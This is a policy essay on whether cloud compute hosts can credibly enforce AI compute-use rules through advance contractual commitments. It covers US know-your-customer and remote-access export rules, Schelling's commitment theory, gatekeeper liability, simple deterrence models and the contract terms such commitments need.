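# Enforcing compute-use rules through advance commitments by cloud providers

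## Cloud hosts and the rules governments want them to enforce

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training the most capable systems takes so much compute that it happens in large data centres, which a fairly small number of companies operate. Governments have written or proposed rules on who may use large amounts of compute, how much they may use, and for what. Because the data centre companies control customers' access to the chips, officials and researchers have looked for ways to involve them in enforcing these rules. One way is an advance commitment, in which a company agrees, before anything goes wrong, to check its customers, report certain events and cut off any customer who breaks the rules.

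### How compute reaches its users

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, mostly the multiplications and additions that neural networks require. Nvidia's H100 is a common example. Operators mount several chips in one computer, link the computers through a fast network into a cluster, and house the cluster in a data centre, which supplies power and cooling. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the clusters used for the leading models of the time had thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators. The largest clusters have grown since.

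A host is a company that operates such chips and lets others use them. Cloud providers are the main kind, but users get compute in four ways, and the host's control over the machines differs among them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | What the host controls | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Host | Hardware, network, customer accounts, and the software that divides machines among customers | Operating system, applications, data |
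| Whole cluster rented to one tenant | Host | Hardware, power, network connection; often little of the software on the machines | Nearly all the software, and which jobs run when |
| Space let to a chip owner | User | Building, power, cooling, physical entry | The chips and everything that runs on them |
| Developer's own site | Developer | Everything | Everything: host and user are one company |

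The legal category that matters most in US policy is "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, applies the term to any service that supplies processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice, while someone else manages most of the hardware. This includes both virtual machines that share a server and "bare-metal" servers that one customer rents whole. A tenant with an entire cluster therefore counts as a cloud customer, even if the host has no software of its own on the machines. The definition seems to exclude a landlord who supplies only space and electricity to a chip owner, as well as a developer's own site, which has no customer.

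That last gap is large because some leading AI companies run their own data centres and others have close partnerships with the biggest cloud firms. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its usage internal. They would also count in-house operators as compute providers, which amounts to asking these companies to police themselves.

### Four kinds of rule and two units

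Some compute-use rules depend on who the user is. A January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Other rules would limit how much compute anyone may use, though a pure cap is still only a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme in which chips would halt automatically after a preset number of operations.

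Whether a rule applies can also depend on what the computing is for. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the US remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence to use remote computing to train models for companies from China and other listed countries, but exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media run. Other rules require information without themselves restricting anything. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must, among other duties, report serious incidents.

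Actual rules often combine these elements, and they count compute in two different units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a job's total FLOP measures how much computation it has used. "Total processing performance" (TPP), the measure in US export rules, describes what a chip could do at full speed. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100s.

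A rough conversion shows how the units relate. Suppose that 750 H100s run for a year and achieve 40% of their peak speed, a plausible figure for a well-run training job. They then perform

750 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

a little under the EU's line. The same cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that the United States chose in 2023. For a host the practical difference is one of timing. It can apply a TPP limit on the day it allots the chips, whereas a FLOP limit obliges somebody to keep a running total, perhaps over months and across several hosts.

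Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models soon covers many more. One group of researchers has already recommended raising the EU's threshold tenfold.

### Why regulators turn to hosts

Most of what governments know about large training runs comes from the companies that run them. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them. A developer near a threshold has a reason to estimate its compute on the low side, or to describe one large run as several small ones.

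Cloud hosts keep their own usage records for billing. A typical host knows which hardware a customer requested and how many hours the customer used it. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a host can use these chip-hours to estimate the total operations a customer ran, without looking at the customer's code or data. Hosts also hold customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses used to log in.

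Heim and colleagues judge the billing-related usage data very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify, while a customer can fake much of the identity data. A host therefore starts out with more reliable information about how much compute an account has used than about who is behind it. Export controls depend on identity, and identity accounts for much of the attention that know-your-customer checks have received.

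Egan and Heim note that a government cannot recall an exported chip or dictate its use, but a cloud host can reduce or end remote access at any time. They use this to argue against a blanket ban on Chinese use of US clouds, which they think would push Chinese firms towards domestic or other foreign suppliers and lose the United States both their business and visibility into their compute use. The argument holds only if the host detects misuse and is willing to act on it.

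Governments have long used private companies to enforce rules. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, and banks keep records, check customers and act against illicit transfers. Compute rules look easier to enforce in one respect, since far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can open a bank account, and few customers want to do such a run. The checks can apply only above a high threshold, which would exempt nearly all customers.

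### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues sort what a host can do for a regulator into four roles, and much of the later discussion uses their vocabulary.

As a securer, the host protects its customers' models and data from theft. This matters for compute rules because a thief who copies a trained model gets the result of a huge training run without needing the compute. Hosts already guard their buildings, patch firmware and isolate customers from one another, while customers secure their own data and staff accounts. The paper rates these defences as probably sufficient against opportunists if the customer is careful, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

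The record keeper stores information about customers and their usage but need not analyse it. The records help a government see where compute is going, tie an account to a real company, and reconstruct events after an accident or a crime. Hosts already perform this role more fully than the other three.

A verifier goes further and checks customers' claims. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model above some threshold, and a customer with a very large cluster declares that it is training several smaller models instead. The host compares the declaration with the usage it observes and flags a mismatch. Heim and colleagues consider it feasible, or likely feasible, to verify identity, recognise large training runs and calculate the compute they use. Checking finer details, such as the kind of data used to train a model, currently requires access to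 the customer's code and data.

A cloud host enforces a rule by restricting access, most bluntly by closing the customer's account. It can also slow a job, stop one workload and leave the others running, or withhold a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government. These measures all work at the account level. Blocking one particular model is much harder because the host would have to see what is running.

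The authors want verification and enforcement to be separate. A host might cut off a customer because of police intelligence that its own checks could never have produced, and a violation the host finds might call for an investigation but no cut-off. The authors also treat reporting as a separate matter. The law may require a host to report large training runs unprompted, or only to respond to warrants.

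The paper's optimism about feasibility deserves some caution, since it rests on public documents, published experiments and interviews with commercial providers, including six on the technical data that providers collect. The paper also offers a conceptual model, not a blueprint. It shows fairly convincingly that hosts have the raw material for the four roles, but it largely leaves open the harder question of whether they could perform all four against customers who are trying to deceive them.

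### The first US attempt

US policy on cloud hosts began as a response to hacking. Foreign attackers rented American servers, used them to steal data or target infrastructure, and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. Foreign resellers made the attackers even harder to trace because they might not record who their customers were. Executive Order 13984, of 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

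Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, extended this framework to AI. It called for US providers to report to the department when a foreign person used their services to train a large model with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have to verify their customers and report such training too. The order set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, one of two elements that Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars* urged the administration to rework.

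On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, published a draft rule to carry out both orders. Each provider would write its own "customer identification program" to suit its size and risks, but every program would have to meet minimum requirements. The provider would collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to run the account. BIS left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome. For customers that are companies, the checks would also cover beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control or own at least 25% of the company.

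Providers would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. If verification failed, the provider's program would have to state when the provider would refuse or close the account, how it would monitor the customer in the meantime, and how a legitimate customer could seek redress. "Knowledge" of a reportable training run would include awareness that one was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring the signs. The Secretary of Commerce could also bar or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers from countries where abuse was common.

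The draft rule did not treat foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies as US providers, which left out part of the industry's overseas business. It also required reports only on foreign customers, so a domestic developer could train a model of any size without its host reporting anything under the rule.

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, accepted the proposal's goal but argued that its measures would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make US providers less competitive. Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called customer identification an important step but urged BIS to delay monitoring AI models until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. Before the draft appeared, some commenters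 had already warned that capable attackers would get round identity checks and that foreign customers might move to non-US clouds.

As far as the public record shows, the rule never took effect. Executive Order 14148 revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation ended the presidential instruction behind the AI-training reports but left in place the 2021 order, which was the separate basis for the identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a Georgetown database of AI policy that draws on a copy from March 2025, describes the rule as proposed and not yet enacted. By late 2026, neither a final version nor a notice of withdrawal had been found.

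Ansari nevertheless credits Order 14110 with showing that reporting by cloud providers is feasible in practice. That seems too generous, because the duty on providers remained a draft. It never required a host to identify a foreign training run or gave a customer a reason to hide one. When BIS took up remote access again in November 2026, it used export controls on the chips, including chips already installed in data centres abroad.

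## What an advance commitment is and when it makes a rule credible

An advance commitment is a host's promise, made before any violation, to take stated steps if a stated event occurs. Suppose a Malaysian data centre company buys chips from an American supplier. In the purchase contract, it promises that if it learns that a tenant belongs to a company headquartered in China, it will tell the supplier within three days and suspend the tenant within ten. The data centre company controls access to the chips, and an outsider could check whether it learned of such a tenant and whether it took the promised steps. It owes those steps to the supplier, which can demand them.

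The word "undertaking" expresses that last requirement, which excludes, among other things, a policy that a host only announces to the public. The host has said what it currently intends to do, but nobody in particular can hold it to that.

A commitment can meet the definition and still be ineffective, because the host could break even a clear commitment without consequence. A commitment makes a rule credible only if customers believe they will probably lose their compute if they break the rule. That belief depends on what the host stands to lose by failing to act when a customer breaks it.

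### How it differs from similar arrangements

Five other arrangements can look much like an advance commitment, and some of them use the same wording. They differ in who can enforce them, what triggers them and what a party loses by breaching them.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | What triggers it | What breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance commitment | The party that received it, such as a government or chip supplier | The event it names | Whatever the parties agreed, such as a forfeited deposit or the loss of future chips |
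| Statutory duty | A regulator or prosecutor, through the courts | The facts that the statute describes | Fines, sometimes criminal penalties |
| Licence condition | The export agency, against whoever holds the licence | Use of the chips outside the licence's terms | Loss of the licence, refusal of later ones, fines |
| Host's terms of service | The host, against its customer | The host's own judgement that the customer broke the terms | Nothing for a host that chooses not to act |
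| Voluntary pledge | Nobody | Whatever the host announced, often in loose terms | Some reputation, if outsiders notice |
| Government-to-government assurance | The other government, against the host state | The host state's failure to supervise as promised | Trade or diplomatic consequences for the state, perhaps none for the host |

Terms of service are the easiest thing to confuse with an advance commitment, because cloud contracts commonly let the host suspend a customer who breaks the law. But the host can choose not to. In an advance commitment, the host promises to suspend the customer and gives someone else the power to make it do so.

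A statutory duty binds every host in the jurisdiction, with or without its consent, until the legislature changes it. Heim and colleagues point out that compute providers already have such duties, including the duty to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

Licence conditions overlap with advance commitments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chip exports to China, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and made customer checks a condition of approval. A licence condition produces an advance commitment if the host holds the licence or if the seller must obtain promises from the host to get it, but not if the condition binds only the seller. The condition also lasts no longer than the scheme behind it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For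 Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User programme, under which vetted data centres could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

An assurance between governments binds the host state. It affects companies on that state's territory only if the state passes a law or makes them sign an agreement.

### Two hard cases

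Many companies would readily promise to "cooperate with authorities", but that promise does not meet the definition of an advance commitment because it names no event and no steps. It leaves open which authority may ask, how quickly the host must respond, and whether cooperation includes suspending a customer who pays on time. A host could reply to every request without acting on it and still claim to have kept the promise. The promise also adds very little, since the host must obey valid legal orders anyway. It would meet the definition if it named an agency, described the form of the agency's request and set a deadline for suspending the account.

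A contract with a precise trigger and precise steps is still not a commitment if the host, acting alone, can escape the duty after it learns of the triggering event. For example, if the host can amend the terms whenever it likes, it can change them when a large customer breaks the rule and carry on. Such a contract only records the host's present policy. A contract does commit the host if it requires six months' notice of any change and keeps the old terms in force for events during those six months, although the protection extends only six months ahead.

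A contract that the host can amend only with the recipient's consent also passes, but it has a different weakness, which the economist Thomas Schelling identified seventy years ago.

### Why the promise has to come first

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how someone can commit in advance to an act he would prefer not to carry out when the time comes. His answer was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He illustrated it with the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. If the buyer only declares that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller, who knows what the house is worth to him, can wait for a better offer. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would leave him worse off than walking away. The seller can see this,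 so he has to take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

A host that threatens to cut off violators is in the same position as the buyer before the bet. Its customers know that it would lose revenue by doing so. Schelling observed that the maker of such a threat has no reason to carry it out, before the event or after. The maker does have a reason to bind himself, because if people believe the threat, he may never have to carry it out.

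A promise to cut off violators costs a host much less if the host makes it before any violation. Suppose a tenant pays $100 million a year and the host puts the chance of a violation at 2%. Promising to cut the tenant off for a year then has an expected cost of $2 million, or less if the promise deters violations. A supplier with scarce chips to sell, or a government with permits to grant, can easily offer the host something worth more than that. Once the tenant has broken the rule, keeping the promise costs the host up to $100 million. Signing early also offends nobody, because the host doesn't yet know which customer it would have to confront.

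A commitment can deter a customer only if the customer knows about it when deciding what to run. No threat can deter a training run that is already finished. Schelling noted that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before anyone makes the threat, since nobody then has a reason to retaliate. A secret agreement between host and government may lead to more cut-offs, but it will not deter customers who are unaware of it.

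A host's advance commitment is both a promise to the government and a threat to its customers. *Credible Commitments*, a text on strategy hosted by the University of California, San Diego, points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. A commitment that deters every violation therefore costs the host only the checks and the paperwork. One that customers doubt costs more, because some of them will test it.

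Schelling also explained why contracts are often weaker commitments than they appear. In the house sale, the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the third party accepts, the buyer is no longer committed. A host and a violating customer would both want such a release. A chip supplier might grant it to get the host's next order, and a government might grant it in exchange for something else it wants from the host's country.

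Schelling suggested making bets with many people, so that buying them all off becomes too expensive, or using institutions whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. He also described handing the threat to an agent who is paid to carry it out and bears none of the further losses. For a host, that could mean a contract under which an outside auditor's finding starts the suspension and the sales department has no say. Schelling also mentioned trucks with signs saying the driver does not control the lock, which work on the same principle.

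Reputation can sometimes enforce a promise as a contract would, which is the strongest argument for voluntary pledges. According to Schelling, this requires outsiders to know both what someone promised and what he eventually did. Outsiders seldom learn what a cloud provider's customers run or why an account was closed. A provider that quietly ignores a violation will therefore usually keep its reputation, so a pledge backed only by reputation is a weak commitment in this industry.

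Ambiguous wording can also let a host escape its commitment. Schelling described negotiators who undo an opponent's commitment by confusing it, for instance by showing that "productivity" is ambiguous, so that the audience cannot tell whether the opponent has kept it. "Training" could be disputed in the same way. A customer could say that it was adjusting an existing model or running tests, and a host that wants to keep the customer has a strong reason to agree.

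### Why the host needs a push

Schelling's bargainers bind themselves because they gain from it, as when a buyer gets a house at a lower price. A cloud provider gains little when its customers obey compute-use rules, and it may profit when they break them, since customers pay the same rent for a forbidden training run as for a lawful one. Some outside party therefore has to give the provider a reason to sign a commitment and carry it out.

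Legal scholars have long studied this arrangement under the name of gatekeeping. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct, but who might be able to prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He set four conditions for success:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves cannot deter it.
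2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
3. Gatekeepers are able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Cloud hosting meets some of these conditions better than others. Direct penalties work poorly against a foreign company that rents through a shell company and keeps no assets where a court could seize them. They work much better against a well-known developer with offices in the country that made the rule, so the case for using hosts is weaker for that kind of customer. Hosts clearly lack a private incentive to enforce these rules, because they have their own reasons to remove customers who do not pay or who attack other tenants, but not customers who are a problem only because of their ownership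 or the size of their training run.

On cost, the newsletter Interconnected made an early case for bank-style customer checks by cloud companies. It argued that only a handful of large clouds matter, compared with more than 4,000 banks in the United States, and that those clouds already meet demanding compliance rules because they serve banks. This is persuasive for the biggest firms but less so for newer companies that rent out AI chips and have smaller compliance departments. The newsletter conceded that such rules would strengthen the incumbents and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had pushed the idea. A large cloud provider may sign a commitment partly because its smaller rivals will find it harder to keep.

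Kraakman's requirement that enforcement stay reliable even when wrongdoers can take their business elsewhere is the hardest to meet. A customer that wants to train a forbidden model can look for a lax host, just as a company that wants to cheat can look for a lax auditor. Strict enforcement by nine hosts out of ten may achieve little if the tenth has enough spare chips. Heim and colleagues similarly say that their scheme's success depends on adoption by many countries, since AI work could otherwise move to places with looser oversight.

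### When a customer complies and when a host acts

A simple inequality gives the condition for deterrence. Let *p* be the chance that the host detects a violation, *q* the chance that it acts on what it detects, *L* the customer's loss from a cut-off, and *G* the customer's gain from the violation. A customer that weighs only these things complies if

p × q × L > G.

Suppose that p = 0.6, L = 300 and G = 100, with L and G in millions of dollars. If customers believe that the host will act nine times out of ten, their expected loss is 0.6 × 0.9 × 300 = 162, which exceeds the gain and deters them. If they believe that it will act only three times out of ten, the expected loss falls to 0.6 × 0.3 × 300 = 54, and violating the rule is profitable, even though the detection system is the same. The break-even value of *q* is 100 ÷ (0.6 × 300), or about 0.56, so customers must believe that the host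 is somewhat more likely than not to act.

Because the three factors multiply, perfect detection deters nobody if the host never acts. The loss *L* also depends on the market. If the customer can move to another host within weeks, *L* might fall from 300 to 150. The expected loss is then only 81 even when *q* = 0.9, so the customer violates the rule.

The formula assumes that the customer keeps its gain even when the host cuts it off. That is roughly right if the host discovers the violation after the customer has finished training and copied the model elsewhere. Worse, a customer that has finished may not need the compute any more, in which case *L* is small. If the host steps in halfway through, the customer loses the unfinished model too, and the condition becomes

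p × q × (L + G) > G.

With the same figures, *q* now has to exceed only about 0.42. Early detection therefore deters more than late detection, even if the host catches the same number of violators.

What the customer believes about *q* should depend on the host's own incentives. Let *R* be the revenue that the host would lose by cutting the customer off and *F* the penalty it would pay for failing to act. The host acts if

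F > R.

An advance commitment works by raising the penalty, *F*. Without a commitment or a law that does the same, the penalty may be close to zero, and the host keeps the customer. The relevant revenue, *R*, is what the customer pays minus what the host could earn by renting the same chips to someone else. If other customers are waiting for chips, *R* may be only the revenue lost while the machines sit idle for a few weeks. For a host that borrowed money to build a site for a single tenant, *R* may be most of the company's income.

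Inaction can also go unnoticed. If *r* is the chance that the party imposing the penalty discovers it, the condition becomes r × F > R. With R = 80 and F = 100, a host that regards discovery as certain will act. If the chance of discovery is one half, the expected penalty is 50 and the host does nothing. The penalty would have to exceed 160 for the host to act. An unaudited commitment therefore needs a much larger penalty than an audited one, but people may doubt that a very large penalty would be imposed. Schelling thought a threat could be too large only if its size made people disbelieve it. A government's threat to end all chip sales to an important ally's main cloud company over one missed report may be too large in this sense.

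The two inequalities also interact through customer size. The customers with the most to lose from a cut-off tend to be the biggest ones, whose revenue the host can least afford to lose. So as *L* rises, *R* usually rises and *q* falls. A penalty fixed in dollars may get the host to act against small tenants but not against the one tenant large enough to train a frontier model. A penalty that grows with the size of the customer's contract would reduce this problem.

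These quantities are hard to measure, and the numbers above only illustrate the logic. Customers may also care about things the model leaves out, such as fines, criminal liability or orders from their own government. A state-backed customer might put *G* so high that no commercial loss could outweigh it. The host can still stop such a customer by cutting it off in time, but the prospect of a cut-off will not deter it from trying.

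### The argument in five premises

The case for advance commitments rests on five premises:

1. The host can detect the violation.
2. The host will act on what it detects.
3. The customer cannot readily replace the compute it loses.
4. The host state allows the host to act.
5. The host can lawfully share the information that enforcement requires.

If all five hold well enough and the loss is large enough compared with the gain, a customer who would otherwise break the rule has reason to obey it.

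Detection, willingness to act and the difficulty of replacing compute correspond to *p*, *q* and *L*. The two legal premises limit these quantities. A court order or a blocking law in the host state can reduce *q* to zero even if the host is willing to act. Restrictions on sharing information lower *p* when a customer spreads its work across several hosts, because no single host sees all of it. They also lower *r*, since a regulator that cannot see the host's records will struggle to tell whether the host ignored a violation.

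A commitment directly changes the host's willingness to act. It can also require the host to monitor better or to get its customers' consent to reporting. It cannot create a new detection method, stop a rival host from offering the same chips, or override the law of the country where the data center is located. A well-made commitment could therefore address the concern that hosts will put revenue first, but it does much less to address the concern that customers will go elsewhere, unless the other hosts sign too.

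### Why not simply legislate?

Legislation could largely remove the need for commitments from hosts inside the legislating country, where a separate commitment would add little beyond detail. A legislature could require every host to check its customers, report violations and suspend violators, and could fine those that do not. The fine would supply *F*. The duty would be public and would apply even to hosts that would never have signed a commitment, and no supplier could waive it in return for an order.

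The objection also became stronger on 19 November 2026, when a US rule placing a legal duty on data centres abroad took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers changes in how a data centre uses its chips after export, even if the company holding them had no part in the export. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives hosts that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system.

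The usual reply is that law may not reach foreign hosts, and the new rule does not settle that doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, which Congress has not passed. The firm finds it unclear whether BIS has the statutory power to impose every part of the rule. A host that expects to win in court will give less weight to the penalty for breaking the rule. But if the host has promised its supplier to suspend certain tenants, that promise may still bind it after a court strikes down part of the rule, provided that the contract does not depend on that part. A host that can do without American chips, however, has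 little reason to make the promise.

Law can also arrive late. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia then grew to serve Chinese customers, apparently within the rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, never came into use. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered these rentals all along, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Hosts therefore lacked a clear rule for about three years. A contract could have supplied one within weeks, but hosts had little reason to sign one while the rentals were profitable and seemed lawful.

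In practice the law relies on contracts anyway. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must now tell buyers that a later change to a restricted use needs authorisation, and BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information or protection they need. Contracts will need new terms to fill these gaps, and many of those terms will be advance commitments.

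Regulators in other industries have used the same combination. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes laws that require firms to reserve inspection rights in their contracts and punish business partners who break the rules. He considers this useful for regulators short of resources but sees a risk of unaccountable private power. Cloud customers face that risk because they are not party to the contract between a host and its chip supplier. A customer can usually go to court to challenge a regulator's wrongful cut-off order, but if the host acts under its supplier contract, the customer may have to rely on terms of service that the host wrote.

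## What a commitment has to specify

A host that promises to cut off violators has to settle about a dozen points with the party that receives the promise. These points need precise wording, even though most look routine, because a vague term can let the host keep a customer it should suspend, or leave an innocent customer offline with nobody to complain to.

### Which customers, and how much compute

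A high threshold spares nearly all customers the paperwork, but the parties have to decide whether it applies to the capacity a customer has at one moment, measured in total processing performance (TPP), or to its accumulated use, measured in FLOP. A threshold for accumulated use needs a time window. Otherwise, a firm that answers customer-service queries on 750 H100s could pass 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months without training anything.

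The parties also have to specify which compute counts toward the threshold. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training run, because developers refine their work repeatedly. A customer's total compute can therefore exceed the threshold even if no single model does.

Customers can also split their work to stay below a threshold. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, some people broke up their payments to avoid the report, which is now itself a crime. An agreement therefore needs a rule for adding up the accounts of related companies. The November 2026 export rule offers some usable wording. According to National Law Review, it counts capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, and it covers access through an intermediary.

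Egan and Heim's scheme shows how an accumulated limit might work. The host keeps a running total of each customer's compute use and sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The host should finish its identity checks before the customer reaches the threshold, and end access at that point if it has not. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or far more. They also note that orders large enough to reach the threshold usually go through a sales team, which gives the host an early chance to ask questions.

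Warnings set at a percentage of the compute threshold give the host the least time to act on its largest customers. At 40% of peak speed, a customer with 4,000 H100s takes about 73 days to reach 10^25 operations, and the 80% warning comes about 15 days before the end. A customer with 20,000 H100s reaches the same total in about 15 days, which leaves the host three days after the warning. Tracing the owners of a foreign company could easily take longer. For large orders, the agreement should require the host to finish its checks before it gives the customer access to the chips.

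### Identity, ownership and records

A host could satisfy a bare duty to "verify identity" by checking a customer's company certificate and working credit card. Egan and Heim's much longer list includes proof of incorporation, directors and board members, the birth dates and nationalities of key staff and beneficial owners, the purpose of the computing, and details of anyone the customer sublets to. A customer whose funding is unclear might have to explain it or lose access.

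Checking only who owns a customer can miss the real user. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes the contractual customer from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing. The agreement should therefore require customers to declare whom they are working for. It should also set dates for repeating the checks, because a company can change hands soon after passing them.

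The parties must agree on which records the host keeps, for how long, and who may see them. If the agreement sets no retention period, the host may be free to delete its detailed logs once the customer has paid. Egan and Heim propose that hosts record refusals of service as well as approvals. Records of alerts that the host investigated and dismissed matter at least as much, because a host that wants to protect a customer will do so by dismissing alerts.

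### The trigger and who declares it

Some triggers are measurable facts, such as a customer holding more than a stated amount of computing power while its parent company is headquartered in a listed country. Others rest on suspicion or on an order from an outside body. An agreement can require less evidence to open an inquiry than to cut the customer off. If it sets one low standard for both, the provider will cut off customers on thin evidence, while a single high standard lets the provider wait for proof that may never come.

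Two parts of the US export rules are useful models for the agreement. The rules define "knowledge" as broadly as the 2024 draft rule did, and Jones Day notes that they treat a buyer's refusal to supply information as a warning sign. If the agreement included similar terms, a customer could not stall an inquiry by staying silent.

A commitment has to define exemptions just as carefully. Legal 500 points out that the US exemption for commercial recommender systems does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. An online shop could therefore lose its exemption by adding a chatbot, so the commitment should require customers to report changes of use.

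The agreement also has to name who declares that the event has occurred. Otherwise, the host and the recipient can each wait for the other to do it. The host knows the most but has revenue at stake, and a chip supplier has sales to protect. A regulator has more legitimacy but may be slow, or may use the power for unrelated political ends. An independent examiner whom the parties name in advance costs money and needs access to the records, but has the least reason to favour either outcome. It would be sensible for the host to open the inquiry and the examiner to decide whether a violation took place.

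### From a query to a cut-off

The host's mildest response is to question the customer. After that, it can refuse the customer extra capacity, slow its jobs, suspend its account, and finally end the contract. Slowing a job, or throttling, achieves little by itself, because a training run at half speed still finishes in twice the time. It makes sense as a temporary measure during a short inquiry.

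Suspension does limited damage if the host preserves the customer's files, because training software regularly saves its progress and the developer can resume from the last save. It is harder to decide whether the customer may copy its files elsewhere in the meantime. Allowing this would let a violator take a half-trained model to another host and lose very little, but forbidding it would deny an innocent customer access to its own property. Freezing the files until the examiner decides seems the best compromise, provided the decision comes quickly.

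A host should shut down a very large job in stages. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns that when tens of thousands of chips go idle together, power draw can swing by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second, which can destabilise the electricity grid (IFP, 2026).

Deadlines have to account for how quickly a customer can compute. In ten days of deliberation, the customer with 20,000 H100s could perform about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A commitment should therefore specify a number of days instead of saying "promptly" or "without undue delay."

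Notice lets a customer correct a mistake, but early notice also gives a violator time to move its files, so the host can freeze the files first and explain immediately afterwards. A short appeal with the suspension still in force serves the rule better than an appeal that automatically restores service, which every violator would use, or no appeal. Without an appeal, the customer will go to court, and a judge may order the host to restore service for months while the case continues. A short appeal also gives an innocent customer a faster answer than most courts could. The host has to write this procedure into its customer contracts so that customers can rely on it.

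### Resellers, audits, penalties and expiry

A reseller with respectable owners can pass every check and then rent the chips to anyone. A flow-down clause closes this gap by requiring the reseller to accept the host's duties and impose them on its own tenants, including any who resell in turn. The host also needs the right and the technical means to suspend one of the reseller's tenants directly. Otherwise it must trust the reseller to act or cut off all of the reseller's customers.

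The notice that exporters must now give under the US rule goes to recipients of the chips, so it typically does not reach cloud resellers, which receive only access to the chips.

An audit can consist of the host's own certificate, an inspection by the recipient, or random checks by an outsider. Heim and colleagues fault recent AI regulation for lacking robust spot-checking (randomised inspections). The auditor should sample dismissed alerts as well as completed suspensions, because an auditor who sees only the suspensions will conclude that the host always acts. Egan and Heim also suggest paying rewards to employees who report violations.

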